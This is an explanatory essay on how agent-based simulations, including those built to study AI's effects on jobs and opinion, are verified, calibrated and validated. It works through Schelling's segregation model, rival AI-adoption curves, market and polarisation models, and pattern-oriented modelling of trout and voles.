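# Standards of evidence for agent-based simulations of AI's effects on society

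## What is an agent-based model, and what does it mean to validate one?

An agent-based model is a computer program in which many simulated actors, or agents, follow rules and interact, and researchers study the overall results. Agents may stand for people, households, firms or animals. Ecologists, epidemiologists, sociologists and political scientists have published such models in growing numbers since the mid-1990s, and people now build them to study how artificial intelligence will affect jobs, wages and public opinion. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues explain in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (2009) that the method is distinctive because the entities in the real system, and the interactions between them, each have their own counterpart in the program. Many other models represent a whole population by an average or by one representative member.

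A program of this kind will nearly always produce some result, whether or not anyone should believe it. The best place to start in judging such results is one of the oldest models in the field, which ran on a tabletop.

### Schelling's segregation model

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how much separation between two groups could come from individual choices alone. Working without a computer, he scattered 138 counters of two kinds at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and left the remaining squares vacant. Each counter stands for a person who wants at least half of the neighbours on the eight surrounding squares to be of the same kind.

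Schelling works from the upper left corner down and to the right, moving each discontented counter to the nearest vacant square where at least half of its neighbours would be like it. Each move changes the neighbourhood the counter leaves and the one it joins, so some counters become discontented and others no longer need to move. He then moves the newly discontented counters, and continues until no counter is discontented.

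At the start, counters of one kind had on average 53% like neighbours, counters of the other kind had 46%, and 43 counters were discontented. At the end, the average counter's neighbourhood, including the counter itself, was 90% its own kind, although the rule required only half. Two-thirds of the counters had no neighbours of the other kind.

A perfectly mixed board, with the two kinds on alternate squares, would also satisfy every counter. One-at-a-time moves do not lead there, because each mover adds a like neighbour to the place it joins and takes one away from its own kind in the place it leaves. Clusters that formed by chance therefore grow, and mixed patches empty. When counters required only about a third of their neighbours to be alike, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, but when they required half, the ratio rose above 4 to 1. Schelling's explanation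 is that a higher requirement makes more counters discontented at the outset, puts each mover among more of its own kind, and makes each move unsettle more of the counters that had been content.

This exercise illustrates nearly all the terms needed to describe an agent-based model. The counters are the agents. The demand and the way of choosing a new square are their rules, and the order in which they act is the schedule. A parameter is a number that the modeller must set before the model runs, such as the demanded share or the size of a neighbourhood. The model's structure is its rules for who acts, on what information, and in what order. A run is one execution of the model. Because the counters start in random positions, the same model gives a spread of results over many runs.

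The schedule, or the order in which agents move, also affects the result. When Schelling started from the same scatter of counters but moved them from the centre outwards, he got a visibly different map, in which about 80% of neighbours were alike and roughly 40% of counters had no unlike neighbours. He judged that the order of moves greatly changes the particular outcome but has little effect on its character.

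Emergence is the appearance of a society-wide pattern that is not written into any rule. Separation is the obvious example, but Schelling also found a difference in density that he had not expected and that none of his rules specified. When he gave one group a stronger demand than the other, the more demanding group ended up more tightly packed, with 17% of the squares in its territory vacant, compared with 37% in the other group's.

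### What individual agents add, and what they cost

On Schelling's board, the overall share of each group stays the same while who is next to whom changes. An equation that tracked only the board's average composition would show no change, but a model of the individuals can represent it. *Meeting Grand Challenges in Agent-Based Models* (An, Grimm and Turner, 2020) argues more generally that statistical and mathematical models cannot fully capture systems whose members differ from one another, interact locally or through networks, and adapt to their surroundings. For example, a technology can spread differently in two economies whose firms have the same average willingness to adopt it, if the keenest firms have many imitators in one economy and none in the other.

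Most agent-based models are too complicated to solve mathematically, so researchers learn what they do by running them. Each run shows the result for only one setting of the parameters and one set of random draws. The line version of Schelling's model is simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper, but he listed five elements of it that a reader could vary. Ten settings of each would make 100,000 combinations, and running each combination a hundred times would take ten million runs. A model of a labour market may have dozens of parameters, many of which no one has measured.

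A modeller must also choose the rules by which agents decide, and several may look reasonable. An and colleagues cite a review of 134 articles on models of land use, none of which had compared alternative models of how agents decide. They also say that early enthusiasm for agent-based modelling faded partly because the method needs a lot of data, is highly sensitive to detail and is difficult to validate.

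### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that the program behaves as described. Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches data. Validation means checking that the model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose. People often confuse the three, but a model can pass one of these checks and fail another. Galán and colleagues point out that a program may do what its designer intended and still be useless for its purpose, and that a program with a mistake in it may serve some purposes well enough. *Towards Standardizing Validation Practices in Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) also distinguishes the three, then sorts 17 approaches to validation, by the data they need, into checks at the level of the agents, the model and the output.

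A variant of Schelling's model failed verification. Schelling's agents want a threshold share of similar neighbours, so they are indifferent between a neighbourhood that is 50% alike and one that is 90% alike. In 2006 the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare replaced this threshold with a response to every small change in composition, and reported that most of the segregation disappeared. Their article won three prizes, but Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy rebuilt the model in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2008) and could not reproduce the result.

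In the Bruch and Mare model, the probability that an agent moves to location *j* is

e^(βx_j) / Σ_k e^(βx_k)

where x_j is the share of the agent's own group around that location, the sum runs over all available locations, and β is the weight of ethnic preference relative to chance. At β = 0 agents move at random. At β = 55 they almost always pick the best place on offer. The 2006 article reported low segregation across values of β from 5 to 55. Van de Rijt and colleagues wrote the program twice, with different programmers and in different languages, and ran it on a grid of 250,000 dwellings for a million steps. Both versions agreed with each other and contradicted the article: at β = 55 these agents segregated even more than Schelling's did.

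They also checked the result with algebra, in a version with only two neighbourhoods. If *m* is a group's share of one neighbourhood, its share in the next period is

e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1−m)))

An exactly even split stays even. Each period multiplies any small departure from it by β/2, so the departure dies out when β is below 2 and grows when β is above 2. At β = 3 the group settles at 93% of one neighbourhood. Bruch and Mare confirmed in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008) that they had found an error in their code while preparing it for public release, and that their findings for varying β were wrong. They maintained that thresholds still affect how segregation unfolds, which the corrected runs support. Some of their agents' preferences came from surveys of Detroit residents, but the published figures understated segregation for those agents too.

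Fitting a model to data can hide a bug. Suppose a coding error makes the program use half the value of β that the user enters. Calibration will then return a β twice as large as it should be, and the program will reproduce the city's segregation as well as a correct one would. Anyone who reads the fitted β as a measure of how much people care about their neighbours will overestimate it by a factor of two.

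A model can be badly calibrated even when its code is correct. At β = 1, the value the 2006 article emphasized, the corrected model produces integration when agents respond to small changes. But at β = 1, under the threshold rule, an agent choosing between equal numbers of satisfactory and unsatisfactory places picks an unsatisfactory one 27% of the time. Van de Rijt and colleagues objected that this is far from what the survey data indicate. The survey-based preferences of white respondents that they recovered from the source code correspond to a β of roughly 11. The conclusion about integration therefore depends on a value of β that the data do not support.

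Validation can fail after both of the other checks succeed. Someone could write a correct version of Schelling's board and tune the demanded share until the separation matches that of an American city. Schelling himself left out organised discrimination, legal or illegal, and the sorting of rich from poor, and said that his own subject might rank third on grounds of civil rights and social equity. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with origins of racial segregation as actually practiced". If a city council used the tuned model to forecast the effect of ending discrimination by landlords, it would get a forecast of no change, because the program contains no landlords. Other models could match the city's separation equally well, which modellers call equifinality.

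Schelling's untuned checkerboard model serves his stated purpose well. He wanted to show that we cannot infer from strong separation that individuals wanted it, and one working example is enough to show that. A model must be validated separately for each use.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Joshua Epstein, who did much to establish agent-based modelling in the social sciences, gave the method its best-known standard. "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence," wrote Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*. In logical notation this is

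∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

Epstein argues that nobody has explained a pattern unless someone has generated it from the interactions of individual agents. He limits this claim to how patterns form. A proof that nobody in a segregated city would gain by moving if everyone else stayed put may explain why the segregation lasts, but not how it arose.

The standard is a meaningful test because a model can fail to grow the pattern it is meant to explain. Epstein and his collaborators placed simulated households in a reconstruction of Long House Valley in Arizona, where the Anasazi people lived until about 1300, and gave them rules that depended only on the environment. The simulated population followed the turning points of the real one and crashed around 1300, but some households always remained, whereas the real valley emptied. One interpretation is that the land could still have supported people and that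 something social drove the last of them out. The failure is still progress, though it rules out only the rules they tried.

As Epstein says, the converse of the motto does not hold. Rules that generate a pattern are a candidate explanation, possibly a weak one. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws an excellent likeness of a fern, but in an order in which no fern grows, with the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then the tip again. When several sets of rules generate the same pattern, he recommends choosing between the sets with evidence about the individuals, perhaps from a psychology laboratory.

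Even the claim that explaining a pattern requires reproducing it in a simulation is open to dispute. Where a law kept two groups apart, a historian can explain the separation by pointing to the law, and a simulation of decentralised choices would add little. Epstein's standard fits best where a pattern plausibly came from many people acting separately, and researchers have to establish that before applying it.

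In 1999 Epstein thought that competing explanations of this kind would be "an embarrassment of riches" for most of the social sciences, since few had even one. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes a method in which a computer starts from the target pattern and evolves agents that produce it. A search can now supply many candidates, so finding rules that work has become the easier part of the job.

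### Two ways AI enters a simulation

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be used in an agent-based model in two ways. The first is as the actors, called language-model agents. A program describes a neighbourhood to a language model in words, asks whether the household would move, and carries out the answer. This replaces Schelling's one-line rule for when a household moves with a system whose reasons are hard to inspect, and the main worry is whether its answers resemble what people would do.

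In the other case, a language model writes the program. The agents may follow rules as simple as Schelling's, and the concern shifts to verification and to choices that nobody specified. Schelling admits that he did not keep strictly to an exact order of moves, and he notes that a discontented counter may find no satisfactory square. A program must specify what happens in both situations. A language model given a one-paragraph description will make these choices without telling the user, who may never learn of them. Galán and colleagues call such additions accessory assumptions, and they call a result an artefact when it depends on one that the modeller wrongly thought harmless. Some simulations use language models in both roles and have both sets of problems.

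This second use has removed most of the labour of building a simulation, so quick simulations of AI's effects are now easy to make. In 2020, An and colleagues still listed a steep learning curve as an obstacle for newcomers, even with free toolkits and shared libraries of models. Today someone curious about AI's effect on entry-level hiring can describe some firms, some workers and a rate of adoption in a paragraph, and have a running program with charts within minutes. Such simulations are also tempting because the changes people most want to ask about have not happened yet, so there are few records to check the charts against. But writing the program was never the larger part of the work. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whom Galán and colleagues quote, found that confirming a model was correctly programmed took substantially more effort than programming it. Checking whether the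 model resembles an economy takes further work.

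## Why can a model that fits the data still be wrong?

People usually check whether a model resembles an economy by comparing its output with past data. A bad match shows that something in the model is wrong, but a good match is harder to interpret, because other models may fit the past just as well and give quite different forecasts. This problem is called equifinality. *How to keep it adequate* (Troost, Huber and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to any two candidate models that can't be distinguished using the given data, whether they have the same rules with different parameter values or different rules altogether.

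### Two forecasts from the same two years

Suppose that firms take up AI by copying other firms that already use it. Let s be the share of firms that have adopted and K the share that could ever adopt. In an agent-based version, firms that could use AI but do not yet do so meet other firms at random, and sometimes copy an adopter. With many firms, the average result follows

ds/dt = βs(K − s)

where β measures how readily firms copy. Growth requires adopters to copy (s) and firms that have still to copy them (K − s), so adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at K. If s₀ is the share at the start, the solution is

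s(t) = K / (1 + ((K − s₀)/s₀) e^(−βKt))

In model A every firm can eventually use AI, so K = 1, and β = 0.7. In model B only 30% of firms have any work that AI can do, so K = 0.3, but these firms copy more readily, with β = 2.6. Adoption starts at 2% of all firms in both models. The formula becomes 1/(1 + 49e^(−0.7t)) for A and 0.3/(1 + 14e^(−0.78t)) for B.

| Years | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
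| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 40% | 23% |
| 10 | 96% | 30% |

For the first two years, the adoption rates in models A and B stay within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other. After ten years, nearly every firm in A uses AI, while adoption in B stopped growing long before. A's estimate of how many workplaces AI will reach is three times B's.

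While s is small compared with K, K − s is nearly equal to K, so adoption grows at a rate close to βK, which is 0.7 in A and 0.78 in B. B starts slightly faster and slows sooner, because 7.6% is already a quarter of its ceiling, and over two years the differences roughly cancel. Early data therefore give a good estimate of βK but very poor estimates of β and K separately. For any ceiling between 0.3 and 1, some value of β fits the early data. With K = 0.5 and β = 1.46, for example, adoption is 4.0% after one year, 7.6% after two, and 49% after ten.

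Real data would also be noisy. In year three the models differ by 1.5 percentage points, but a survey of 1,000 firms has a margin of error of about two points at that level, so even a third year of data would do little to distinguish them. In year four the models predict 25% and 19%, and the same survey would easily tell them apart. That is too late for someone who has to decide in year two, but evidence other than the total share of adopters could distinguish the models sooner.

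### The same curve from different rules

More years of data do not always help. Suppose now that firms take no notice of each other. Each firm has a break-even price, below which AI is worth buying, and the price of AI falls steadily from p₀ as p₀e^(−gt). Let the share of firms whose break-even price is above p be 1/(1 + (p/m)^a), where m is the median break-even price and a is larger the more alike the firms are. After t years the share of firms with AI is then

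1 / (1 + (p₀/m)^a e^(−agt))

If a = 2 and the price starts at seven times the median break-even price and falls by about 30% a year (g = 0.35), the formula becomes 1/(1 + 49e^(−0.7t)), which is exactly model A.

The totals can never distinguish these two accounts, however long the record or large the surveys. Troost and colleagues would call this a failure of structural identifiability, meaning that both accounts imply the same behaviour in every observed situation. Models A and B fail only on practical identifiability, because they differ too little for the available data to show it.

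The effect of a policy depends on whether firms copy each other or respond to falling prices. Suppose a government gives AI to a further 2% of firms at the start, chosen at random. If firms copy, there are now twice as many adopters to copy, and adoption in year three is 25% instead of 14%. If firms respond only to price, the gift doesn't affect other firms, and adoption in year three is 16%. If the government instead halves the price for everyone, adoption in year three rises to 40% under the price rule but stays at 14% under the copying rule, which does not include price. An analyst with perfect data on past adoption would have no grounds for preferring one policy to the other.

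### Open systems

Philosophers call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by data. The best-known argument about what it means for simulations comes from Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They concluded that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true. This is a much stronger demand than checking that a program matches its description, and they accepted that an algorithm inside a program may be verifiable. They were writing about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, but they expected the argument to hold for many economic models too.

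The argument begins with closed systems, in which nothing outside the stated conditions can affect the outcome. Its example is a person who says she will stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere but incomplete. A test of "if p, then q" can rule out outside interference only in a closed system. Models of real places are never closed, because modellers know the parameters only in part, lose detail below the scale of the model, and compare the model with measurements that already depend on assumptions.

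When a model does not match the data, the modeller knows that something is wrong but often cannot tell whether the main idea or a supporting assumption is at fault. Modellers usually respond by adjusting the model until it fits. Oreskes and colleagues consider a match worse, because a different model could have produced the same output, and two errors may have cancelled each other out. The adoption models show how easily this happens. If A is correct, B's ceiling is 70% too low and its copying rate is nearly four times too high, yet B fits the first two years very well.

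Concluding that a model is true because it matches the data is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. Even if a correct model would produce the observed data, a wrong model could produce them too. Similarly, a woman who stays home when it rains may also be at home on a sunny day because she wants to finish her paper.

Hydrologists sometimes go back years later to check the forecasts of groundwater models that had reproduced past measurements well. One review covered five such checks, and none found that the model had accurately predicted the future. Sometimes the modellers had the wrong picture of the system, and sometimes conditions changed in a way they had not anticipated. Several models had been fitted to short records that did not cover the range of possible conditions. Five is a small number, and groundwater is not a labour market, but modellers of AI adoption also have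 to work with a short record, and theirs comes from a period of change.

### Confirmation in degrees

The purely logical part of this argument applies to every empirical claim, as Oreskes and colleagues themselves say, so it cannot be a special reason to distrust simulations. Nobody has verified the theory of evolution in their sense either. They say that observations that agree with a model support it without proving it: "Confirmation is a matter of degree". Support grows with the number and variety of observations.

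Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this more precise. For two models A and B and some data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last term is how much more plausible A was than B before seeing the data. The term in square brackets is how much more probable the data are if A is true than if B is. A good fit means that A makes the data probable, but it favours A over B only if B makes the data less probable. Surveys of 1,000 firms that found exactly model A's figures in years one and two would favour A over B by only about 1.01 to 1. A survey that matched A in year three would favour it by a little under 3 to 1, and one in year four by several hundred thousand to 1, if sampling were the only source of error. For the copying and price models the ratio is exactly 1 every year, so the data should not change how plausible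 anyone thinks one is relative to the other.

The copying and price models produce the same series of totals, but other evidence could distinguish them. A researcher could ask firms why they bought AI, or check whether adoption jumped when the price fell. Oreskes and colleagues hold that one can choose between empirically equivalent models only on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or politics. This seems too strong for social models, since far fewer of them are equivalent on all possible evidence than on a single chart.

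The model's purpose also matters. A blog post, *Double Edged Rejoinder* (2016), calls the fear of equifinality overstated. It considers a scientist who builds a model to check whether a minimum wage causes unemployment. She has to decide how many firms and workers there are, how they find each other and what they produce, and many reasonable choices give the same answer. If all of them do, she doesn't need to know which is right. Similarly, anyone who wanted only next year's adoption figure could use either A or B. Equifinality is a problem when models that agree about the past give different answers to the question being asked, and researchers usually find this out only by building the rival models.

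Troost and colleagues add that a model's good performance in observed situations carries over to new ones only if both come from the same statistical population. This condition fails after a structural break, which a new technology may cause. The forecast then depends on whether the model has the mechanism right. The old data can help only by ruling out some of the candidate mechanisms, and only if those candidates would have produced different results in the observed situations.

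### Rival models of market prices

Economists who study financial markets have faced this problem for decades. Prices in very different markets share statistical regularities, which economists call stylised facts. Extreme price changes are far more common than they would be if changes followed a bell curve (fat tails). Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days (volatility clustering), although the direction of one change barely helps predict the direction of the next.

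Many agent-based models reproduce these facts, and *Heterogeneity and feedback in an agent-based market model* (Ghoulmie, 2004) lists the competing explanations. In some models, traders imitate each other. In others, they switch between following trends and trading on what they think an asset is really worth. In still others, they act only rarely or differ in their time horizons.

Ghoulmie's own model has no imitation and no trend-followers. Each day all traders receive the same news, a random number. A trader buys if the news is good by more than a personal threshold, sells if it is bad by more than that threshold, and otherwise does nothing. The excess of buyers over sellers moves the price. Each trader then has a small chance, between one in ten and one in a thousand, of resetting the threshold to the size of the latest price change. Since traders reset at different times, they come to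 differ even if they all started the same. These rules are enough to produce clusters of turbulence and bursts of activity with no cause outside the market, along with returns whose direction is unpredictable.

So these patterns can appear even when traders don't imitate each other, and we can't use them to determine whether real traders do. *Simulation of Stylized Facts in Agent-Based Computational Economic Market Models* (2018) describes such models as providing sufficient conditions for the stylised facts. Epstein gave the same status to any set of rules that generates a pattern. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) applies the same caution to simulations whose agents are language models.

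The choice of model can change the predicted effect of a policy. Some economists favour a small tax on every financial trade, to discourage short-term speculation. Pellizzari and Westerhoff (2009), in *Some effects of transaction taxes under different microstructures*, put the same simulated traders into two kinds of market. In an auction where traders' orders are matched directly with each other, the tax drove orders away, so each remaining order moved the price further, and the tax was unlikely to reduce volatility. In a market where specialist dealers always stand ready to trade, the tax could reduce volatility by discouraging speculators. Yet Fricke and Lux, in a working paper from the Kiel Institute, found largely positive effects from a small tax in an auction market. Their model reproduces some of the statistical patterns seen in real markets, for certain parameter values. A regulator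 who chose a model because its price charts looked realistic would still not know what the tax would do.

Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, point out that Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 model reproduces the historical paths of output, capital, labour and wages, but so do conventional growth models, which make quite different assumptions about firms. Reproducing labour's past share of income is therefore a fairly easy test for a simulation of AI's effect on wages. They also warn that a model with enough adjustable parameters may be able to generate any result.

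A correct model can also fail to fit the data. Chance makes an agent-based model's results vary from run to run, but history happened only once, and nobody knows whether it was a typical outcome. Suppose a district of 100 firms starts with two AI adopters, and the model has firms copy one another. One run can easily end the second year with four adopters and another with twelve. If the real district has twelve, a modeller who insists on a close match may reject the correct model, or raise its copying rate to fit what was only luck.

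### Rival models of polarisation

At least two well-developed families of agent-based model describe opinion polarisation, in which a population splits into camps that move further apart. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) compares them on whether a personalised feed, which shows people mostly views close to their own, makes polarisation worse.

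In reinforcement models, people who lean the same way give each other new arguments for their side, and both become more extreme. People who disagree hear arguments against their own views and move towards each other. In rejection models, people with similar views settle on an average, while people with very distant views dislike each other and move further apart. Suppose a person at +0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1 talks to someone at +0.3. A reinforcement model might move both to +0.4, while a rejection model would average them to +0.25. If the person at +0.2 instead talks to someone at −0.9, a reinforcement model moves them towards the centre, while a rejection model may push them away from it.

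Reinforcement models and rejection models can both produce a polarised population. In a reinforcement model, people polarise because they have too much contact with like-minded people, so a personalised feed increases polarisation. In a rejection model, they polarise because they have contact with opponents, so a personalised feed reduces polarisation, and even the most extreme users drift back as they talk to slightly less extreme ones. *Linking theory and empirics* (2021) reports the same split in the wider modelling literature. The rise in polarisation in many Western countries is therefore no evidence about whether personalised feeds are to blame.

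Keijzer and Mäs found that studies of individuals could not settle the matter either. The ample support for reinforcement came from research on offline conversations. One large field experiment found that exposure to the other side's content reduced people's hostility but left their political opinions unchanged, while another found that people who saw strongly opposed content became more extreme. Some mixture of the two families of models may describe people best, but there are too many possible mixtures to choose from without better measurements.

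Two years later, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024) set out to make the missing measurement in *Polarization on social media*. They recruited people on Facebook, recorded their opinions before and after showing them arguments from different political positions, and estimated how far and in which direction each person moved. People generally moved towards the views they saw, and more so when they felt politically close to the source. Evidence that they moved away was weak and confined to very large disagreements. When the researchers put these estimates into their agent-based model, less personalisation led to less polarisation. This result assumes that people respond to years of a real feed roughly as they responded to arguments in the experiment, which the experiment could not test.

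## How does matching several patterns at once rule models out?

The Facebook experiment helped to separate two families of polarisation model because it measured how far one person moves after reading one argument, rather than polarisation itself. Ecologists have built a general method on this idea, called pattern-oriented modelling. Its best-known statement is a 2005 paper in *Science* by the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues. Ecologists needed such a method because populations of voles and other small mammals rise and crash in cycles, and Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012) note in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* that modellers usually can't identify the mechanism from the cycle alone. They also need to know, for example, how the cycle changes with weather, latitude and type of predator.

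### The procedure

A modeller first states the question, which determines what patterns matter. A pattern is any clear regularity in observations that a model may or may not reproduce. Patterns in births are of little use for studying how animals choose where to feed, and adding births to the model to match them would only complicate it.

The modeller then lists patterns at different scales, such as the movements of single animals, the make-up of a group and changes in population size, and decides what counts as reproducing each one. The test may be loose (more animals in summer than in winter) or tight. When Topping and colleagues tested a large existing model of field voles, they required the simulated ratio of males to females on a given date to come within 2% of the ratio in a Finnish study.

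Next, the modeller writes several versions of the rule most in doubt and runs each in the same program, under the conditions in which people observed the patterns. The modeller rejects any version that fails to reproduce one of the patterns. The modeller then needs another pattern if several versions remain, or another rule if none does.

The last step is to set the remaining unknown parameters. The modeller runs the surviving version with many combinations of values, discards every combination that misses a pattern, and uses all the others to answer the original question. The patterns must be fitted together because a value that makes one come out right may spoil another. Topping and colleagues found that if they drew the Finnish site too simply, they could not match both the Finnish data and vole densities in a range of Danish habitats, so they had to draw a more realistic map.

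Matching a pattern is evidence for a model only if the pattern emerges from the model's rules. *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of crowded plants. As the plants grow, some die, and the average mass of the survivors rises along a line with a typical slope. A model that contains the equation for this line will reproduce it even if the rest of the model is wrong. A model in which neighbouring plants compete for light could fail to reproduce the line, so a match is evidence for its rules.

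### Why weak patterns can exclude more than a strong one

Gallagher and colleagues call a pattern strong if it clearly indicates the process behind it, and weak if many different processes could produce it. They say several weak patterns together can provide at least as much information as one strong pattern.

Several weak patterns together can rule out more models than one strong pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models and a strong pattern eliminates all but 50. A weak pattern that a third of the candidates can reproduce leaves 333. If each further weak pattern eliminates two-thirds of the remaining models, three weak patterns leave 37 candidates and five leave 4.

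Matching more patterns helps only if each new pattern eliminates models that passed the earlier ones. If the same 333 candidates can reproduce all five weak patterns, the last four eliminate no further models. Modellers therefore look for patterns at different scales. Figures for total AI adoption in two successive years will tend to eliminate the same models, while an observation about single firms may eliminate others.

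### How much detail a model needs

Patterns also help a modeller decide how much detail to include in a model. Grimm and colleagues argue that modellers learn most from a middling level of detail, which they call the Medawar zone after the biologist Peter Medawar. A model that is too simple leaves out important processes and has few outputs to compare with observations. For example, an equation for total adoption doesn't represent individual firms, so observations of individual firms can't be used to test it. A very detailed model is slow to run and hard to understand, and its many parameters make it more likely to fit the data by accident. To find a level between these, the modeller can include only the parts needed to produce the chosen patterns.

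The Medawar zone is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured where it lies. Topping and colleagues say that models built this way typically have 10 to 20 parameters. Their vole model belongs to a much larger program, in which a single run took 30 minutes to 12 hours. They kept a rule that male voles may kill young that are not their own, even though it did not affect how well the model matched any of the patterns. Real voles do this, and it might matter in sparse populations. Keeping it is reasonable in a model meant to answer many questions, but none of their tests supports the rule.

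### How trout choose where to feed

Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, used this method to find out how trout choose where to feed. A trout's best place depends on both food and danger. Moving water carries food past the fish, but in fast water a trout uses more energy swimming than it gets from the food. Deep water hides large trout from birds, while very small trout are safer in the shallows, where big fish can't reach them.

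The researchers simulated a 184-metre stretch of Little Jones Creek in California and divided it into cells with different water depths and speeds. Every day, each simulated trout moves to the highest-scoring cell within 200 body lengths, and larger fish get the food first. The researchers compared three ways of scoring a cell and kept everything else the same.

Under the growth rule, the score is how much the fish would grow that day. Under the survival rule, it is the fish's chance of surviving that day's dangers other than starvation. The third rule uses a quantity called expected maturity,

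EM = S × F × M

where S is the chance of surviving those other dangers for the next 90 days, F is the chance of not starving during that time, and M is the fraction of adult size that the fish will have reached by the end. The fish assumes that today's conditions will last. Small daily risks add up over 90 days. In one test, fish under the growth rule preferred a cell where their chance of surviving each day was 0.9962. Since 0.9962⁹⁰ is about 0.71, they would have a 29% chance of dying there within 90 days. Fish under the expected maturity rule preferred a cell with a daily chance of 0.9999, which gives a risk of about 1%, and which still had enough food.

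Railsback and Harvey took six patterns from earlier studies of real fish, and decided in advance what would count as reproducing each one.

| Observed pattern | Growth | Survival | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest fish holds the best feeding place, and the next largest takes it when that fish is gone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish move to the edges of the stream in a flood, then return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
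| Young trout move to faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young trout move to shallower, faster water when predatory fish are present | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Adults accept more danger to get more food when food becomes scarce | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The flood pattern didn't eliminate any of the rules. In a flood, the middle of the stream is bad for both feeding and survival, so fish leave it under every rule.

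The seasonal pattern ruled out both the growth rule and the survival rule. Warm water raises a trout's energy needs in every cell, so the best cell for growth and the safest cell stay the same. Fish following the growth rule used water moving at 45 to 46 centimetres per second in every season, and fish following the survival rule used water moving at 25. Under the expected maturity rule, the average speed rose from 25 centimetres per second at 5°C to 31 at 20°C, because fish that burn more energy have to eat more to avoid starving within 90 days.

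The food shortage pattern worked the same way. When the researchers cut food by two-thirds, the ranking of cells by growth or by safety didn't change, so fish under those two rules stayed where they were. Under the expected-maturity rule, four of the five fish immediately moved to a cell with twice the daily risk and the most food.

Railsback and Harvey had adjusted the model's parameters only to get reasonable overall rates of growth and survival, not to match the six patterns. But the perfect score for expected maturity is slightly too high. In the studies of predators, real trout moved to faster and shallower water. Under expected maturity, the average depth fell from 35 to 27 centimetres, but the average water speed barely changed, from 20.5 to 21 centimetres per second. The researchers point out that shallow water in the experiment they were imitating was also fast, whereas the simulated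 stream had slow shallows too. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

The expected maturity rule also has an adjustable number that the other two rules lack, its 90-day horizon. With a 10-day horizon, starvation is unlikely and the rule gives much the same choices as the survival rule. However, the researchers chose 90 days for reasons that don't depend on the six patterns, one being that longer horizons made little further difference.

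They left out a fourth theory, in which fish choose the cell with the lowest ratio of danger to growth, because this ratio gives nonsensical results where a fish would lose weight. They argue that this theory would have failed to reproduce the seasonal and food-shortage patterns anyway, because the cell with the lowest ratio stays the same when growth changes equally everywhere.

In *Population-level analysis and validation of an individual-based cutthroat trout model*, Railsback, Harvey and colleagues (2002) then compared the model with patterns observed in whole trout populations. It reproduced several of them, but not how the variability of fish numbers differed between age groups. The researchers suggest that the sites may have differed, that deaths from predators may be more random than the model assumes, or that the field study may have misjudged the ages of fish.

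### Opposition to a power plant

Researchers have also applied the method to people. In 2011 the company AES filed plans to replace a power plant in Redondo Beach, in Southern California, with a cleaner one a third the size. Many residents objected, and the official environmental review received 231 comments from citizens over 20 months. *Spatial Validation of Agent-Based Models* (2022) tests whether an agent-based model can reproduce the locations those comments came from.

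The model has one agent for every 1,000 residents and uses census data for agents' locations, education and income. Agents who live closer to the plant care more about it. They try to influence each other, form campaign groups and send comments. A parameter called talk-span controls how connected they are.

The researchers divided the area into 58 census block groups and compared the real and simulated comments in three ways. The first was Moran's I, a measure of clustering that is close to 0 when busy and quiet areas are scattered at random and higher when neighbouring areas are alike. It was 0.48 for the real comments, 0.25 for the simulation with a low talk-span, and 0.39 when the researchers pooled simulation runs over a range of talk-spans.

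Two maps can have the same Moran's I but clusters in different places, so the researchers also compared the number of comments in each area. The pooled runs explained about 65% of the variation in the real numbers. The researchers then looked for local clusters of areas with many or few comments. The model correctly identified five of the six main areas of opposition and about half of the quiet areas.

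The model predicted many comments from areas just north of the plant, outside the city limits, although residents there did not comment. The city government had told its own residents that it opposed the plant, but the model had no city boundary. The researchers recommend adding one.

The 65% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers compared talk-span settings using the same comments they used to report the fit. They did have an independent reason to expect the higher setting to be more realistic, since local campaigners were well organised. All three tests use the same map, so they provide much less information than three separate patterns would. The researchers also didn't test any rival rules. Agents' concern depends on how far they live from the plant, so a model in which people never talk to each other, and comment less the further away they live, might produce a similar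 map. One of the researchers is a principal in the firm that developed the software.

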